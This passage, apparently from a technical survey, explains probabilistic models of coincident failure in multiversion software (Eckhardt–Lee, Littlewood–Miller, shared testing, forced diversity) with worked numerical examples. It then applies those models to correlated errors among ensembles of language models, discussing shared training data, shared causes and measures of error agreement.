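As the number of versions grows, the share that fails on demand x approaches θ(x). A very large vote is therefore almost always right on demands where θ is below one half and almost always wrong where it is above. Its probability of failure approaches the total probability of the demands where θ is above one half, plus half the total probability of any where θ is exactly one half. In the example, θ is above one half only for demands 3 and 4, so the limit is 0.004 + 0.0045 = 0.0085. A vote of five versions already fails with probability 0.0066, and a vote of thousands would fail nearly 1.5 times as often as a single program.

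If versions failed independently, voting would help whenever a single version was right more than half the time. Under the model, voting can make the system worse even when the versions are right on more than 99% of demands, as they are in the example.

Eckhardt and Lee give a condition that guarantees voting does no worse than a single version, for any odd number of versions. A vote gains exactly as much on a demand with θ = 0.3 as it loses on one with θ = 0.7, and the same holds for any two values equally far from one half. Voting is therefore safe if, for every range of difficulties above one half, demands in the mirror-image range below one half are at least as probable. A process that never produces a difficulty above one half satisfies this condition automatically. The example violates it, because demands with θ = 0.7 are nine times as probable as demands with θ = 0.3. The condition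 is sufficient but not necessary, so voting can still be worthwhile when the condition fails.

There can also be a best number of versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's constructed cases, a vote of seven is more reliable than a smaller or larger one. This can happen when the probability that a version fails is far below one half on the demands where voting helps, and only slightly above one half on those where it harms. A few versions are enough to make the vote reliable on the first kind of demand, while its failures on the second kind increase slowly as versions are added.

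Eckhardt and Lee thought that an extreme case, in which 60% of programs fail on the same inputs, was perhaps highly unlikely. Experiments with human programmers support this view so far. In Knight and Leveson's experiment and in NASA's 1985 project, fewer than half of the versions failed on any one demand, so neither set of programs crossed the threshold. This helps to explain why the average vote of three still beat the average single version in both.

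The threshold of one half depends on what counts as a failure. Like Knight and Leveson, Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed whenever most versions fail, because they assume a critical system with no safe state to fall back on. Where many different answers are possible, a voter could instead accept the most common one, which might be right even if most versions were wrong, provided that their wrong answers differed from each other.

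### What the model cannot tell an engineer

The squared term θ(x)² depends on what Salako and Strigini call the "independent sampling assumption", that the draw of one version has no influence on the draw of another. They think such perfect isolation is unlikely in practice. Even developers who never talk to each other often have a similar education and use the same reference books.

Suppose, for example, that in one project out of ten the manager sends all the teams a mistaken clarification, which makes every version fail on a particular demand, and that in the other nine projects no version fails on it. Over many projects θ is 0.1 for this demand, so the model gives a probability of 0.01 that two versions both fail on it. The true probability is 0.1, because the versions always fail together or not at all. Communication can also help. A correct clarification removes a likely fault from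 every version, and Salako and Strigini argue that partly connected teams might on average build a more reliable system than completely isolated ones. The Eckhardt–Lee result is therefore not a strict lower limit on how often versions fail together.

The model also assumes that all the teams follow the same process. If they use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989) show in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that the versions could then, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

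A more practical obstacle is that nobody can work out θ for a new project. It describes a whole population of possible programs, almost none of which anyone will ever write. Estimating it for even one demand would take many independently written versions, but an ordinary project has two or three. For this reason, Popov and Littlewood call the model "essentially a conceptual one".

Experiments with many versions can do better. To calculate how often versions fail together, we need to know how widely θ varies, but not which demands are hard. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial distribution for this purpose. It assumes that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one whose two parameters can be fitted to the numbers of versions that fail together.

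Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, have made large samples much easier to obtain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, obtained 48 usable versions of the Knight–Leveson program this way. Even 48 versions give only a rough estimate of θ for any single demand. If none of them fails on it, θ could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also applies to the programs those agents tend to write, and human programmers may find different demands difficult.

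Even exact knowledge of θ would give an engineer only an average over versions that might have been built. In the five-demand example, two independent draws produce programs that fail on exactly the same demands 46% of the time, so the second version adds no protection. Another 42% of the time, the two programs have no failing demand in common, so the pair never fails. In the remaining 12%, demand 4 is the only one on which both fail. The average over all pairs is 0.0037, but no pair has that failure probability.

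For the same reason, a pair that never fails together does not refute the theorem, any more than two heads in two tosses prove that a coin is biased. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to hardware, where engineers usually predict one device's reliability from tests on others of its type. The average can help a manager decide, before the work begins, whether a second version is likely to be worth paying for. The manager cannot use it to certify the two programs that the teams eventually deliver. Littlewood and colleagues insist that somebody still has to measure those programs' joint failures.

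## The Littlewood–Miller model: building versions by different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a demand that is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption to model forced diversity, in which each team uses a different method, such as another programming language or way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. The versions may still fail together more often than independence predicts, but this is no longer a mathematical certainty.

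### From variance to covariance

Call the two methods A and B. A version built by method A fails on demand x with probability θA(x), and a version built by method B fails with probability θB(x). The teams still work in isolation, so for a fixed demand

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x).

Averaging over the demand profile gives

P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term is the covariance, which is the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB]). This product is positive on demands that are harder than average for both methods or easier than average for both, and negative on demands that are harder than average for one and easier for the other, so the covariance can have either sign. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

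The covariance can be negative. Suppose there are two equally likely demands, and method A has a difficulty of 0.2 on the first and zero on the second, while method B has the reverse. A version built by either method fails on one demand in ten on average, so if failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one in a hundred. They never fail together, because the covariance of −0.01 exactly cancels that 0.01.

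The change also affects what an observer can learn from a failure. If the version from A fails, the demand is probably hard for A, but not necessarily for B:

P(B fails, given that A has failed) = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA].

If the demands that trouble A tend to be easy for B, A's failure makes B's less likely.

However, the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. The probability that both versions fail cannot be negative, so the covariance cannot be less than −E[θA] E[θB]. If each version fails once in 1,000 demands, a negative covariance can reduce the probability that both fail by at most one in a million, whereas a positive covariance can increase it by almost one in a thousand.

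Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation, which has the same sign as the covariance, for two sets of programs. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for programs from an experiment in which Knight and Ammann had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. Showing the negative correlation required 13 programs built by one method and 29 built by the other, far more than a real project would have. Littlewood and colleagues currently see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

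Individual pairs of versions can still fail together less often than independence predicts. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, paired each of Knight and Leveson's nine Virginia programs with each of the eighteen from Irvine. They describe this pairing as a very weak form of forced diversity. In 72 of the 162 pairs, at least one program never failed. In another 54, both programs failed but never on the same demand. The remaining 36 pairs accounted for all the joint failures. Because of them, both programs in the average pair failed together about 30 times as often as independence would predict.

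### A second method for the five demands

The five-demand example from the preceding section shows how hard independence is to achieve when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues supply only one development process, used here as method A. The difficulties for method B are invented, and the results below are new calculations, not published figures.

| Demand | Probability of the demand | θA(x) | θB(x) | Both fail |
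|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Methods A and B have nearly opposite weaknesses. Demand 2 is the hardest for B but the easiest of the last four for A, and demand 4 is the hardest for A but the easiest of those four for B.

Demands 2 to 5 make up 1% of the traffic. When one of them arrives, the version from A fails with probability 0.58 and the version from B with probability 0.245. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail with probability 0.142, but the actual probability is 0.0975. The pair does better on these hard demands than an independent pair would because the covariance is negative.

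Over the whole profile, the result is very different:

P(both fail) = 0.001 × 0.09 + 0.004 × 0.12 + 0.0045 × 0.07 + 0.0005 × 0.18 = 0.000975,

E[θA] E[θB] = 0.0058 × 0.00245 = 0.0000142.

The pair now fails about 69 times as often as it would if failures were independent. The only change is the addition of demand 1, which is easy for both methods. Joint failures become a hundred times rarer, because they can happen only on the remaining 1% of demands. But each version's failure rate also falls by a factor of a hundred, so the product of the two rates, which is the joint failure rate expected under independence, falls by a factor of ten thousand.

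To match independence over the whole profile, the pair would have to fail together on only about 0.14% of the hard demands, instead of 9.75%. When failures are rare, even a small overlap makes joint failures more frequent than independence predicts. Two methods can have opposite weaknesses on hard demands and still have a positive covariance, because versions built by either method rarely fail on ordinary demands.

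Forcing diversity is still worthwhile here. The mixed pair fails together with probability 0.000975, compared with 0.0037 for two versions from method A and 0.0012 for two from method B. When a version from A fails, a second version from A also fails 64% of the time, while a version from B does so 17% of the time.

A published example has the same pattern. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) applied the model to hardware, with components such as pumps in place of programs and operating conditions in place of demands. He imagined a system with two components of type A and two of type B. No component failed on 16 of the system's 20 demands, and he treated the other four demands as four separate kinds of environment. From these figures he estimated that a mixed pair would fail with probability 0.0656, an AA pair with 0.0906 and a BB pair with 0.0756. The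 mixed pair is the most reliable, but its failure probability is more than twice the 0.0288 that independence predicts. Within the four environments where components failed, his estimates imply slightly fewer joint failures than independence would (0.203 against 0.219). As in the five-demand example, joint failures exceed the independence prediction only when the demands without failures are included.

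Hardware engineers can estimate the covariance from records of earlier systems that used the same types of component, if those records link each failure to the conditions at the time, but a new program has no such records.

### Sharing out the methods

Suppose that an engineer can afford several versions and has to decide which method to use for each. For a 1-out-of-2 system, the answer follows from the fact that (θA − θB)² cannot be negative. On every demand, therefore,

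θA θB ≤ ½ (θA² + θB²).

So, averaged over the profile, a mixed pair fails no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. An engineer who has no reason to prefer AA to BB should therefore build AB. The mixed pair is strictly better than that average unless the two methods have the same difficulty on every demand that can occur.

Littlewood and Miller extended this to larger 1-out-of-n systems. They assume indifference, meaning that exchanging one method for another would not change the engineer's estimates of the system's reliability. If there are as many methods as versions, the best design uses each method once. If there are fewer methods, it uses all of them as evenly as possible. For example, with five versions and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC.

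Indifference between the methods has to cover pairs as well as single versions. Littlewood and colleagues write that forced diversity always improves a 1-out-of-2 system if the reliability of the single versions stays the same, which is not quite true. Suppose there are two equally likely demands, on which method A has difficulties of 0.2 and 0.4 and method B has difficulties of 0 and 0.6. Single versions from both methods fail 30% of the time. An AA pair fails 10% of the time, an AB pair 12% and a BB pair 18%, so an engineer who already has a version from A would do better to build the second from A as well.

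A less reliable method can also provide the better partner. In the five-demand example, versions from A fail more than twice as often as versions from B, yet a version from B is better paired with one from A than with another from B. If all of A's difficulties were a quarter higher, the second version from B would be the better partner. An engineer would therefore need to know the difficulties quite precisely to choose between them.

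These recommendations apply before anyone knows which demand will arrive. On demand 4 alone, two versions from B both fail with probability 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the mixed pair. Littlewood points out that in any particular environment, the better of AA and BB always beats AB.

For 2-out-of-3 voting systems, however, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule without conditions that nobody can verify in practice. Littlewood and colleagues add that a vote among three versions, each built by a different but equally reliable method, can be worse than a vote among three versions built by one method, which in turn can be worse than three copies of a single program.

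For example, suppose there are three equally likely demands and three methods. Each method has a difficulty of zero on a different demand and 0.9 on the other two. A single version then fails 60% of the time, as does a vote of three copies of it. A vote of three versions built separately by the same method fails 64.8% of the time. With one version from each method, every demand is hard for exactly two versions, and the vote fails when both of them fail, which happens 81% of the time.

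A 1-out-of-3 system built from the same mixture would never fail, because one of its versions is right on every demand. Built from a single method, it would fail 48.6% of the time. The mixture guarantees one correct version on every demand, but a majority vote needs two. (The failure rates would be absurd for real software, but the order stays the same if these three demands are a tiny fraction of the traffic and the rest are easy.)

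### Choosing when nobody knows which method is better

Managers seldom know enough about their methods to apply these results directly. According to Littlewood and colleagues, they usually know which mistakes people tend to make with a method, but not how often those mistakes cause failures in use. Methods also consist of many separate choices. Two programming languages and two ways of testing give four combinations, and a manager who knows how the languages differ and how the tests differ still can't tell how the combinations differ. Littlewood and Miller described a method as a sequence of decisions and showed that different decisions make different failure behaviour likely, but managers cannot calculate how different it will be.

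Instead of forcing diversity, the manager could let each team choose its method. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, shows that, under a form of indifference between two methods, forcing diversity gives an average failure probability no higher than leaving the choice to chance. In the five-demand example, if each team chose by tossing a coin, half of the projects would have two versions built by the same method. The average pair would fail with probability 0.0017, compared with 0.000975 if the manager required one version from each method.

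Popov and colleagues removed the assumption of indifference and looked at the worst case. They asked how likely a project is to deliver a 1-out-of-2 system that exceeds some limit on its failure probability. Let qA be the probability that a version built by the better method exceeds the limit, and qB the corresponding probability for the worse method. At worst, whenever the more reliable version fails, the other fails too, so that the second version gives no protection on any demand. The system then exceeds the limit whenever both versions do. If the two developments turn out well or badly independently of each other, the risk with forced diversity is

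qA × qB.

If the teams choose freely and each picks the better method with probability α, the risk is

(α qA + (1 − α) qB)².

Free choice is safer only if each team's probability α of picking the better method is greater than 1 / (1 + √(qA/qB)). Suppose the better method produces an unacceptable version in 5% of projects (qA) and the worse one in 50% (qB). Forcing diversity gives a 2.5% risk that both versions are unacceptable, while letting teams choose by tossing a coin gives a risk of about 7.6%. Free choice is safer here only if teams pick the better method more than about 76% of the time. If they pick it no more than half the time, forcing diversity is never riskier, however much the methods differ.

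The possible losses from forcing diversity and from allowing free choice are also unequal. If the teams would have picked the better method 90% of the time, forcing diversity multiplies the risk by at most 2.8. If they would have picked the worse method 90% of the time, free choice can be any number of times riskier than forced diversity. Forced diversity is therefore a form of insurance for a manager who doesn't know how reliable each method will be.

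The argument is weaker if the manager has good evidence about which method is better. Using that method twice would cut the worst-case risk from 2.5% to 0.25% in the example, but it would give up the chance that versions built by different methods fail on different demands. Popov and colleagues have no theory that predicts how large that benefit would be. Their result covers only 1-out-of-2 systems, and they expect voting systems to need more complicated models.

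They illustrate the result with programs that people had written in C and Pascal to solve a mathematical problem called Factovisors. When they drew pairs without regard to language, 2.3% of the pairs failed together on at least one test, compared with 1.6% of pairs with one program in each language. (The totals show that the 2.3% includes each program paired with itself. Without those pairs it would be about 2.2%.)

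Mixing languages helped because only 10% of the Pascal programs were faulty, compared with 21% of the C programs, and every mixed pair contained a Pascal program. The worst-case argument predicts this kind of protection. The improvement did not come from different faults. Among pairs in which both programs were faulty, only 24% of the C–Pascal pairs never failed together, compared with about 40% of the pairs drawn without regard to language. The comparison is rough because only three of the Pascal programs were faulty.

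### Programs and demands are interchangeable

Littlewood and Miller also found an exact mathematical symmetry in Eckhardt and Lee's model between the choice of a program and the choice of a demand. The symmetry is visible in a table with a row for each possible program, a column for each demand, and a mark wherever a program fails on a demand. Averaging down a column gives the difficulty of that demand, and averaging along a row gives the failure probability of that program.

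Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns two programs run on the same demand. A similar result holds for one program run on two demands. It fails on both more often than independence predicts, because the program may be a poor one. In the original five-demand example, the four possible programs have failure probabilities of 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, but once it has failed on one, its chance of failing on the next rises to 0.80%. For a second program on the same demand, the chance rises much more, to 64%, because failure probability varies much less between programs than between demands.

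In both cases, the extra failures arise because two events share the outcome of one random choice. Testing can introduce another shared choice.

### Testing every version on the same cases

Testing all versions with the same cases makes each more reliable but can make them more alike. Popov and Littlewood modelled this by treating the set of test cases, or test suite, as a random draw. They again assumed perfect detection and repair.

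Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on demand x after testing with suite t, and let ζ(x) be the average of this over all the suites that the testers might have used. If each version gets its own randomly drawn suite, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one,

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where the variance measures how much the result depends on which suite, T, the testers happened to draw.

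For example, imagine a demand on which 40% of untested versions fail. Half of the possible test suites would expose all the faults responsible, and the other half would expose none. After testing, a single version fails on this demand with probability 0.2. Two versions both fail with probability 0.04 if they are tested with separate suites, and 0.08 if they share one. Without testing, both would fail with probability 0.16, so sharing a suite halves the probability but reduces it less than using separate suites.

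Shared testing also violates the conditional independence that both models assume. Even for a fixed demand, one version's failure is evidence that the suite missed the relevant faults, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Knight and Leveson avoided this by giving every program its own acceptance test, but Popov and Littlewood say that using a common suite appears to be normal practice. They suggest that a clarification sent to every team could be modelled in the same way.

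If the versions come from different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If it is negative, test suites that are good at exposing one method's faults tend to be poor at exposing the other's, and testing both versions with the same suite could produce a more reliable pair than using separate suites. Popov and Littlewood do not know when this would happen, or whether it is realistic.

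In practice, the choice may depend on cost. If test cases are expensive to write but cheap to run, it makes sense to write two suites and run both versions on both. In the example, each version would then fail on the demand with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, but the pair would fail with probability 0.04, the same as with separate suites. Under the model's assumptions, the pair is never less reliable than with separate suites, because each version has passed all the tests in its own suite and those in the other. If running the tests is expensive, separate suites are the better use of the money.

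Back-to-back testing is a cheaper form of shared testing. Engineers run the versions on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, but they cannot detect a same-answer error, where the versions all give the same wrong output. In the worst case, every coincident failure is a same-answer error, and back-to-back testing improves each version without improving the system.

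In the earlier example, two versions each fail on ten of 10,000 equally likely demands, with one demand in common. If they give the same wrong output on that demand, back-to-back testing can remove the nine other failures from each version but leave the shared one in both. Each version becomes ten times as reliable, but the pair still fails once in 10,000 demands, so it is now no more reliable than either version alone.

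## From program versions to trained models: what carries over and what is predicted

Neither Eckhardt and Lee's model nor Littlewood and Miller's is specific to code. Both require only a distribution of demands, a distribution of versions and a way to tell success from failure, all of which exist for language models. The assumption that versions are drawn independently fits least well. AI developers train their models on the same web pages, sometimes use the outputs of one another's models as training data, and tune their models to the same benchmarks (published sets of questions with known answers). Their models can therefore fail together for reasons other than the difficulty of the demand.

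### From programs to training runs

For a trained model, a demand is a prompt plus any documents or earlier conversation it comes with, because these can change the answer. The demand profile is the mix of prompts that users send. A benchmark has its own profile, which usually weights every question equally, so a failure rate measured on a benchmark may not hold in use.

For a trained model, the development process consists of the training data, the architecture (the design of the neural network) and the training recipe (the stages of training, their settings and any human feedback). Choosing models from developers who do these things differently is a kind of forced diversity. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) warn against confusing such decisions with their effects, because managers control the decisions but usually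 don't know what the effects will be. Two models from different companies may still fail on the same prompts. Salako and Strigini point out that people who buy finished versions choose the development processes only indirectly, by choosing products. The same applies to anyone who builds an ensemble from commercial models.

For trained models, a training run takes the place of the random draw of a program. Training normally starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so repeating it produces a slightly different model. The population of possible models can be limited to reruns of one recipe, or it can include models that would have resulted from other choices, such as filtering out different web pages, or models from every developer who might have done the job. The difficulty function θ depends on this population. If every rerun of one recipe fails on a prompt, θ is 1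 for that recipe, but it might be 0.6 across all developers. The value of 1 applies to a company that combines several runs of its own recipe, and 0.6 applies to a customer who picks suppliers at random.

Unlike a deterministic program, a language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it may answer a prompt correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. Salako and Strigini note that the theory can handle this if a probability replaces the yes-or-no record of whether a version fails. Let f(m, x) be the probability that model m fails on prompt x. Then

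θ(x) = the average of f(m, x) over all the models that training might produce.

Two models that are trained separately and sample their outputs independently still both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so Eckhardt and Lee's result is unchanged. For example, θ is 0.5 for a prompt if half of the possible models always fail on it and the other half never do, and also if every model fails on it half the time. In both cases, two separately trained models both fail with probability 0.25.

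The two cases differ when one model answers the same input x twice. If every model fails on x half the time, both answers are wrong with probability one quarter. If half of the models always fail on x and the rest never do, that probability is one half. In general, the probability that both answers are wrong is θ(x)² plus the variance of f(m, x) across models, because both answers depend on the same training run. Voting among repeated answers from one model can therefore remove errors it makes occasionally, but not errors it makes every time.

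### When shared training breaks independence

Common training material doesn't automatically violate conditional independence. Salako and Strigini point out that θ already includes the "mental blind spots" that similarly educated developers share, because these make some demands harder for everyone. Likewise, if every language model has seen too little Welsh, Welsh prompts are difficult for all of them, and two models can still be independent draws.

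Failures are not independent when they depend on a shared influence whose outcome is unknown. Salako gives the example of two teams with similar technical education. Once the manager has chosen the teams, their difficulty functions account for their typical mistakes. Before the choice, the teams' common background is unknown, and it links their failures.

Suppose two AI developers train models on the same crawl (a bulk download of web pages), and one widely copied page in it may give the wrong dose of a drug. Someone who has inspected the crawl and found the mistake can treat questions about the dose as hard prompts. Anyone who hasn't inspected it but sees one model give the wrong dose can infer that the mistake is probably in the crawl and that the other model will probably repeat it. For this person, the two failures are dependent even though the prompt is fixed.

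Training one model on another's outputs links the two more directly. The new model may copy the old one's mistakes, but it may also learn from the old one's correct answers and fail less often. Communication between teams of programmers can likewise spread mistakes or prevent them, and Salako and Strigini found no general rule for when it does more good than harm.

Tuning models to the same benchmark resembles testing every program with a common test suite, the case that Popov and Littlewood modelled. In both cases the benefit can extend beyond the test, since repairing a fault in a program usually corrects its behaviour on many untested demands. But their assumption of perfect repair cannot be relied on for language models, because further training changes weights throughout the network and may make a model more likely to fail on some prompts.

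### A term for the shared cause

Salako extends the earlier models by adding whatever the developments have in common as a further random quantity. Call this shared cause S. Once its value s is known, the two models are separate draws again, so for a fixed prompt

P(both fail on x, given s) = θA(x, s) × θB(x, s).

Usually nobody knows s. Averaging over its possible values adds a covariance, just as averaging over demands did in Littlewood and Miller's model:

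P(both fail on x) = θ̄A(x) × θ̄B(x) + Cov_S(θA(x, S), θB(x, S)),

where the bars mark averages over S. Averaging over the prompts as well, and applying the same rule to θ̄A and θ̄B, gives

P(both fail) = pA pB + Cov_X(θ̄A, θ̄B) + E_X[Cov_S(θA, θB)].

Here pA and pB are the models' overall failure probabilities. Cov_X, the difficulty term, is Littlewood and Miller's covariance. The last part is the shared-cause term, the average over prompts of the covariance that S creates on each one. If S is known or has no effect, this term is zero and Littlewood and Miller's formula remains. (The derivation assumes that S has no influence on which prompts arrive.)

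This example uses invented figures to illustrate the terms. A pharmacy uses two models, A and B, to answer questions. Both models learned from the same widely copied page, which has a 50% chance of being wrong.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Long calculations | 8% | 40% | 20% |
| Questions about the page's facts, if the page is wrong | 2% | 90% | 90% |
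| The same questions, if the page is right | 2% | 10% | 10% |

Overall, A fails on 5.1% of prompts and B on 3.5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.18%. The difficulty term adds 0.97 percentage points, because long calculations and questions about the page are harder than average for both models. The shared-cause term adds another 0.32 points, because the page misleads both models or neither. Both models therefore fail on 1.47% of prompts, about eight times the rate under independence.

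Anyone who checked the page would replace this average with 2.27% if the page was wrong, or 0.67% if it was right. The shared-cause term would then be zero, because questions about the page would just be hard prompts or easier ones.

Salako and Strigini use "decoupling" to mean replacing a shared influence with separate ones that have the same probabilities. If A and B learned from separate crawls, each with an even chance of containing the mistake, each model would fail as often as before, but they would fail together on only 1.15% of prompts. When both versions come from the same process, decoupling can never make the average pair worse, because the covariance it removes is a variance, which cannot be negative. If the shared material were removed instead, leaving no medical pages, the two models might have less in common, but each would probably fail more often.

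Decoupling is also safe for models from different processes if the shared cause makes every prompt harder for both or easier for both. Suppose two developers hire the same people to score their models' answers. If careless scoring makes both models worse on every prompt, the developers would do better on average by hiring separately.

A shared cause can also push two models in opposite directions, which makes its term negative. Suppose a publisher will license its medical archive to only one of two developers, with an even chance for each, and that on some prompts a model fails 10% of the time with the archive and 50% without it. Each model fails 30% of the time on average. If each developer independently had an even chance of getting the archive, both models would fail together 9% of the time. Because exactly one developer gets it, both fail together only 5% of the time.

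### Evidence that models share causes

The clearest test would be to train models with and without a particular shared source. Comparing finished models gives less direct evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the same-company effect was only 2.2 points. When 20 models rated job applicants' résumés, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

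Some of the closest matches have an obvious explanation. Two Meta models, one for text and one for text and images, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, which fits with the second being based on a related text model. But Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. These two models were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, so anyone who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

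Models with nothing in common may choose the same wrong answer because the question makes it tempting, so agreement on wrong answers is not in itself evidence of a shared cause. The extra agreement among models from the same company is better evidence, but it doesn't identify the cause. These models may have learned from the same text, from each other's outputs or from the same human feedback, and a variable for the company's name doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Kim and colleagues could not even obtain the size or base architecture of many of the proprietary models.

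Kim and colleagues also cite two findings from 2025 about similarities inside the networks, which they suggest may explain the correlated errors. Jha and colleagues translated between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. Wolfram and Schein found that activations, the values a network computes on the way to its answer, are consistent at similar depths across models. The explanation is plausible because models that represent prompts in the same way may tend to fail on the same ones. But models could also become similar by learning the same correct facts, and the similarity of their representations doesn't measure how often they fail together.

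Researchers who compared image classifiers had already needed to separate common errors from the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the share that their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

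The numerator of κ equals twice the sum of the difficulty term and the shared-cause term, so κ cannot show how much each contributes. For the pharmacy's two models, κ is about 0.31 and would be the same if the whole excess came from difficulty. Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which suits the study of coincident failures but not the study of same-answer errors. Kim and colleagues describe a later measure by Goel and colleagues that counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

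### What the theory predicts for ensembles

If a cause affects all existing models in the same way, nobody can distinguish it from difficulty by observing those models. There is only one web and one history of AI development to look at. A test for shared causes has to compare models that have a cause in common against models that don't.

Even without shared causes, differences in difficulty between inputs should make two models fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates. Individual pairs may be exceptions, so evidence against this prediction would require a large set of models in which the average pair matched the product. The effects of difficulty and shared causes would then both be negligible, or would happen to cancel out.

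The joint failure rate should exceed the product of the individual failure rates by more for two models from the same family (the same developer or the same base model) than for two models from different families. A single difficulty function for all models cannot explain such a gap. Either different prompts are hard for different families, or the models in each family share a cause of failure specific to that family. An equal excess within and between families would count against both explanations.

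Raw counts of joint failures can make models from the same family look more correlated than they are. Suppose that all failures are independent, and that models from one family fail on 10% of prompts and models from another on 2%. Averaged over the two families, a pair from the same family fails together on 0.52% of prompts, compared with 0.2% for a mixed pair. This gap comes entirely from the families' unequal reliability, and it disappears once the product of the two models' failure rates is subtracted from each pair's joint failure rate.

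Joint failures should also be more common on hard prompts, a prediction that again assumes only that some prompts are harder than others. The test would be circular if researchers called a prompt hard because the same models had failed on it together. They can avoid this by ranking the prompts by difficulty with one group of models and counting joint failures in another. If the second group failed together no more often on the hardest prompts than on the rest, difficulty would be a poor explanation for joint failures.

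A shared cause should make failures somewhat dependent even among equally difficult prompts, where they would be independent if difficulty were the only factor. In practice, estimates of difficulty, θ, are rough, so small differences in difficulty could look like the effect of a shared cause. A developer could avoid this problem by training many small models with one recipe, some on the same sample of text and others on separate samples from the same source. If pairs trained on the same sample failed together no more often than other pairs, the choice of sample would not be an important shared cause.

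The difference is much clearer in larger ensembles. The next table shows how many prompts in a million every model fails on, if all the models have B's failure rates from the pharmacy example.

| Number of models | Independent failures | Difficulty only (separate crawls) | Difficulty and a shared crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 8,290 | 11,490 |
| 3 | 43 | 3,141 | 7,941 |
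| 5 | 0.05 | 651 | 5,931 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 20 | 3,487 |

If failures were independent, each added model would make joint failures about 29 times rarer. If failures are correlated only because some inputs are harder than others, the second model makes joint failures about four times rarer, and the third makes them less than three times rarer. Returns therefore diminish even without a shared cause, and a shared cause makes them diminish faster. The shared crawl increases the joint failures of two models by about 40%, but it makes ten models fail together about 180 times as often as they would with separate crawls, so it accounts for nearly all the joint failures of the ten.

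A constant improvement from each added model would count against this prediction, provided the models were added in random order. The order matters because adding a very different model after five similar ones might produce a large improvement, even if returns were falling on average.

The last prediction is that the all-wrong rate, β (the share of prompts on which every model fails), may have a floor above zero, however many models an ensemble contains. Difficulty alone produces a floor only if θ is 1 on some prompts, but a shared cause can produce one even where θ is lower on average. If the wrong page always misled every model, β could not fall below 2% when the page was wrong, although the average difficulty of the affected prompts might be close to one half.

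If β kept falling towards zero as more models were added, that would be evidence against a floor. A floor is harder to confirm, because another model might still succeed where the others failed. A developer could test whether a suspected source is responsible by training a model without it and running that model on the prompts that all the others failed.

The theory does not predict whether models will fail together more or less as they improve. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) represented a better development process as one that makes each fault less likely, and found that the benefit of a second version could rise or fall as the process improved. The results of the experiments with human programmers were also mixed. Knight and Leveson's more reliable programs seemed to gain more from being combined, while the NASA programs gained less under the demand profiles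 where they were individually more reliable. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate language models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

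## How often pairs of language models make the same mistake

Eckhardt and Lee modeled how often two versions of a program fail together, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. A pair can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Three ways to count shared errors

The simplest measure is the joint failure rate, the share of questions that both models get wrong. A second is the correlation between the models' records of right and wrong answers. If they fail on shares pA and pB of the questions, the correlation is

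(P(both fail) − pA pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)).

It is zero if the failures are independent and one if both models fail on exactly the same questions. The third measure, agreement on errors, is how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

Suppose that three pairs of models each answer 1,000 questions with four options. The results are invented.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
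|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of each model | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Both fail | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 48 | 25 | 18 |
| Joint failure rate | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Agreement on errors | 40% | 50% | 90% |

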